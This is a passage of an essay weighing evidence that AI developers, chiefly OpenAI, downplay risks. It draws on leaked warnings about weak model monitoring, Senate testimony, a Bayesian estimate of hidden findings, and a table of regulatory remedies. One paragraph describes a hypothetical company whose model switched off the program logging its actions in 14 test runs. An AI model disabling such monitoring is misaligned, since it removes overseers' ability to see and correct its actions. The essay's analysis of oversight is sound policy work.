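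The leaked emails show how a company can fail to produce a finding. Months before the attack, two employees warned top executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to Business Standard, the employees said that the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time, and that the company added no security measures.

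Weak testing is the best-supported explanation for the missing disclosures, although contracts and job positions probably explain some of the silence too. But weak testing is hard to distinguish from a lack of anything dangerous to find, because in both cases the company's files contain no alarming result. Neither a whistleblower nor a court order can therefore show which is true, and finding out requires testing the models properly.

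### How much the silence should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability given new evidence, shows how much the conclusion depends on the chance of a leak. In this example, the odds start out even that a company has hidden at least one dangerous finding. If it has hidden nothing, insiders will name nothing. If it has hidden something, there is a 40% chance that an insider would have revealed it by now.

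Suppose 100 of 200 companies have hidden a finding, and each hidden finding has a 40% chance of being leaked. If insiders expose 40 companies, 160 remain with no leak, and 60 of those (37.5%) have a hidden finding. If the chance of a leak is 80%, insiders expose 80 companies, and 20 of the remaining 120 (about 17%) have a hidden finding.

Someone who starts out more trusting or more suspicious will end up somewhere else.

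| Starting probability of a hidden finding | After silence, if a leak had a 40% chance | After silence, if a leak had an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13% | 5% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 17% |
| 80% | 71% | 44% |

People sometimes make false accusations, so it isn't quite right to assume that an innocent company always meets with silence. But if one innocent company in ten faced a false accusation, the 37.5% would rise only to 40%.

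The chance of a leak matters far more, and it depends on how many people know. If each person has a 10% chance of talking, the chance that at least one talks is 41% with five people and 79% with 15. These figures assume that each person decides independently, but these people have signed similar contracts and fear the same managers, so all 15 may well stay quiet for the same reason.

The lack of disclosures is fairly good evidence against a habit of hiding dangerous results, but weak evidence against a single hidden result. If each hidden finding has an independent 40% chance of getting out, a company hiding ten has a 99% chance of seeing at least one exposed, compared with 40% for a company hiding one.

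Other secrets took more than a year to come out. Kokotajlo described the India test about a year and a half after it happened, and the public learned of the 2023 break-in about 15 months after OpenAI's staff did. A dangerous result from 2024 would by now have had longer than either to leak, which is a reason to choose a leak probability above 40%. But both examples are secrets that did come out, so they may make leaks look quicker and more likely than they are.

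These numbers don't measure the probability that a model is dangerous. A company that barely tests its models would score very well on this calculation because it would have no findings to leak.

### Three meanings of "downplay"

People who accuse AI developers of downplaying risks may mean that the developers conceal known results, avoid looking for bad ones, or describe risks more mildly in public than inside the company.

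There is little evidence of concealed results. In 2023 Reuters reported that researchers had warned OpenAI's board of an AI breakthrough before Altman's dismissal, a story that Senator Warren's office cited in its letter. By that account, the researchers did not hide the discovery from the directors. It might count as suppression if the breakthrough was dangerous and the board then kept it from the public, but the former directors have never said that this happened.

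The evidence that developers don't look hard enough is much better, and OpenAI has partly defended the practice in public. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) wrote that the company could not anticipate every abuse or failure of its technology, so learning from real-world use was vital. He called this approach "iterative deployment", which means releasing models to gradually larger groups of people and improving them as problems appear. David Robinson attacked the same approach when he resigned, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

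Altman had a point, because no laboratory could have predicted everything that hundreds of millions of people would say to ChatGPT. And OpenAI hardly deceived anyone about a policy it explained to the Senate. But the policy only excuses faults that were hard to find beforehand. Anthropic had published a test for flattery years before GPT-4o's bad update, and executives had received emails describing exactly what they were failing to monitor.

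### Toner on talk inside and outside the companies

Helen Toner's Senate testimony of September 2024 bears on whether AI developers speak differently in public and in private. She said the biggest disconnect between AI insiders and everyone else was over AGI. Policymakers and the public often treated it as science fiction or "a marketing ploy", she said, while the companies' scientists and engineers were entirely serious about it. Many thought they could build it within 10 or 20 years, and some within as little as one to three. She said the same people believed that building it could be incredibly dangerous.

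Toner illustrated the companies' fears with things their leaders had said openly. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%. Altman had said the bad case was "lights out for all of us". The disconnect existed largely because outsiders didn't believe what the executives said, or thought they said it for effect.

Toner's testimony about OpenAI's safety work is more useful to the company's critics. Senator Josh Hawley read out Altman's 2023 assurance to the same subcommittee that OpenAI tests any new system extensively before release and brings in outside experts for "detailed reviews and independent audits". Hawley asked Toner whether that was accurate. According to Hendrix, she answered that the company's activities could accurately be described that way, and that the real question was "how much is enough?"

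Toner was under oath, she had voted to dismiss Altman, and a sympathetic senator had invited her to call his statement false. She declined, so it probably wasn't plainly false, but it was vague. "Extensive testing" could describe six months of work or one frantic week. Toner pointed out that a safety team might help to design a product from the start, or it might receive the product a couple of weeks before launch and do what it can. She said she wasn't referring to a specific incident at OpenAI. But a company could describe either team's work in the same reassuring terms, and the public couldn't tell the difference.

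Hawley also asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public. Toner said it depended on how fast the company's research progressed. She had serious concerns if its most aggressive predictions were right, and was somewhat less worried if they were wrong. She was judging OpenAI's precautions by whether they would be enough for the systems it expected to build, and they looked much worse by that standard than they did for the chatbot it was already selling.

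### What Altman has told the public

Altman made the same distinction in 2023, to the opposite effect. In a passage that Senator Warren's office quoted, he told senators it was "vital" for AI companies to meet safety requirements, including testing before release and publishing the results. Yet in the same testimony he wrote that the benefits of the tools OpenAI had already released "vastly outweigh the risks". He warned about future AI in general while reassuring senators about the products OpenAI was selling, which is consistent but also commercially convenient.

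Altman wrote in his Senate testimony that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before making it publicly available, but Bing users in India were already talking to GPT-4 partway through those six months. It is unclear whether Altman knew that when he testified. If he did, he gave the Senate an incomplete account of a safety process, which would be another case of misreporting.

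Altman also wrote that OpenAI maintained "strict internal security controls" and had built others to prevent insiders from stealing models. William Saunders later swore that he and hundreds of colleagues could at times have bypassed the access controls. These statements could both be true, because OpenAI could have had controls that its staff were able to bypass, but senators could not have told from Altman's statement how weak those controls were.

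The break-in is the clearest example of OpenAI speaking more mildly in public than to its own staff. In April 2023, its executives told employees that a hacker had got into the company's messaging systems. Altman's written testimony to senators, which OpenAI dates to 22 June, contains no obvious lie about the hacker, but its section on cybersecurity describes constantly improving defences and does not mention the break-in.

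By 2026 Altman sounded less worried about safety research, at least some of the time. He told The New Yorker that much of traditional AI safety didn't match his "vibes". Tech Brew found him vague about OpenAI's plans, which still included safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects". This was a much weaker commitment than promising a fifth of the company's computing power. But OpenAI had hired a new head of preparedness from Anthropic that February, and Altman said the hire would let him "sleep better tonight", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. After the Hugging Face attack, he endorsed a proposal for limits on the whole industry.

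So his statements seem to depend on the audience and on what has just gone wrong, rather than moving steadily from alarm to calm. Because they vary this way and few of his private remarks are known, it is difficult to show that he believes one thing and tells the public another. Murati also complained that he told different people opposite things, so there may be no single private view to compare with the public one.

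### The case that developers exaggerate

Many sceptics think that AI companies exaggerate their risks rather than downplay them. On this view, a chief executive who warns that his product might end civilisation is also telling investors how powerful it is. Warnings attract attention and talented staff, and they can lead to expensive rules that only rich companies can afford. Altman's support for regulation in 2023 is as consistent with this theory as with sincere concern.

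The theory has spread beyond Silicon Valley. A Chinese article on 凤凰网 describes a running joke about AI launches, in which someone sees the new model and collapses as if watching a nuclear explosion. Besides the companies' official risk reports, the author wanted real evidence that AI had to slow down. The article also quotes people who mocked Robinson's resignation. One proposed that anyone who quits an AI company on grounds of conscience should have to disclose how much stock they own and how much they have sold.

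That would be a reasonable rule, but it wouldn't discredit many of the accusers. Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both gave up, or were ready to give up, large sums to speak. And someone who has already sold their shares may be the first person who can speak honestly without risking their value.

Casey Newton of Platformer predicted in June 2024 that the open letter would work as a Rorschach test, with readers who already feared AI welcoming it and those who didn't seeing more dire warnings without compelling evidence. He found the safety debate a bit tedious because the harms from language models had so far been "funnier than they have been terrifying". That was a fair description of much of the public evidence at the time, but it is badly out of date after the deaths described in the lawsuits and the attack on Hugging Face.

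Toner's evidence also counts against the idea that talk of AGI is all marketing. She described scientists and engineers who took AGI seriously among themselves, and companies that were spending billions to build it. People don't usually keep up a sales pitch in private, though they could be sincere and still wrong about the danger.

Developers can also exaggerate one kind of risk and downplay another. A warning that a model could help plan a biological attack is frightening, but it also suggests that the model is very capable. Reports that a chatbot flatters unstable people, or that a company leaves passwords exposed online, don't make the developer look impressive. If developers cared only about their image, they would publish the risks that make their models seem powerful and hide the embarrassing ones.

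OpenAI's record only partly fits that prediction. It quickly published the biological risks of o1, but was slow to disclose the break-in and the way safeguards weakened in long conversations. However, it also published the embarrassing result that its default model had given acceptable answers in only 27% of difficult mental health conversations, which a company merely advertising its power would have had no reason to release.

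### Which remedy fits which problem

Most proposals for regulating AI developers would help with some of these failures and do nothing for others.

| Problem | Remedy | A case it might have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed findings | A legal duty to publish test results, and protection for insiders who report hidden ones | GPT-4o's safeguards in long chats, if OpenAI knew of the weakness early |
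| Weak testing | Outside audits and minimum test periods | The week of tests on GPT-4o |
| Weak security | Security standards, with outside inspections | The access gaps that Saunders described |
| Misreported process | Testers and auditors who report directly to the board | The three additions to GPT-4 |

Laws protecting whistleblowers would help the people who speak and make silence stronger evidence that there is nothing to reveal. In the calculation above, where nobody had leaked anything, raising the chance of a leak from 40% to 80% cut the probability of a hidden finding from 37.5% to 17%. Honest companies should therefore welcome such laws. The laws are useful only if employees know about them. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher who testified alongside Toner, suggested explaining them to new staff during orientation, according to Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*.

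Figures from company hotlines would help too. Senator Warren's office asked Altman how many reports OpenAI's hotline had received since it opened in March 2024, how many had reached the directors, and whether the company had punished anyone who used it. A lack of reports about hidden results would be much more reassuring if hundreds of employees had used the hotline than if nobody had trusted it enough to call.

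A duty to publish results can backfire without a duty to test, because it gives companies a reason to test less. Suppose Tarn, the invented company whose model switched off the program that recorded its actions, must publish everything it finds. It can publish the 14 bad runs and lose customers, or it can cut testing from three weeks to four days and publish a clean report. Saunders avoided this problem by asking that outsiders test models before and after release and that the results be shared.

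Audits can also cover information that companies have good reasons not to publish. Toner proposed that a federal authority license auditors, to whom companies could show this material in confidence. She also wanted developers to report on their internal deployments. Such reporting matters more now that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to keep their strongest models for internal use.

Minimum test periods are simpler to enforce, but they would help less than they seem to. Three weeks would have given GPT-4o's testers time to investigate ambiguous results, but more time would not have exposed the flattery in the 2025 update, because OpenAI had no test for it. A rule specifying what to test for would have been more useful in that case.

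Security is easier to regulate because inspectors already know what good security looks like. OpenAI would benefit from inspection, partly because an inspector with legal powers would be harder to ignore than independent researchers. Such researchers told the New York Times in 2026 that they had found bugs that let them read OpenAI employees' internal communications, and others that would have let them see users' chat logs. They said OpenAI at first disregarded their reports, according to Business Standard.

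Auditors of AI models have a harder job. Toner told senators that there were no agreed scientific methods for comparing models' capabilities or assessing their risks, so she also wanted public money for research on measurement. Without better methods, an auditor could confirm that a company had run all the tests it promised and still not know whether its model was safe.
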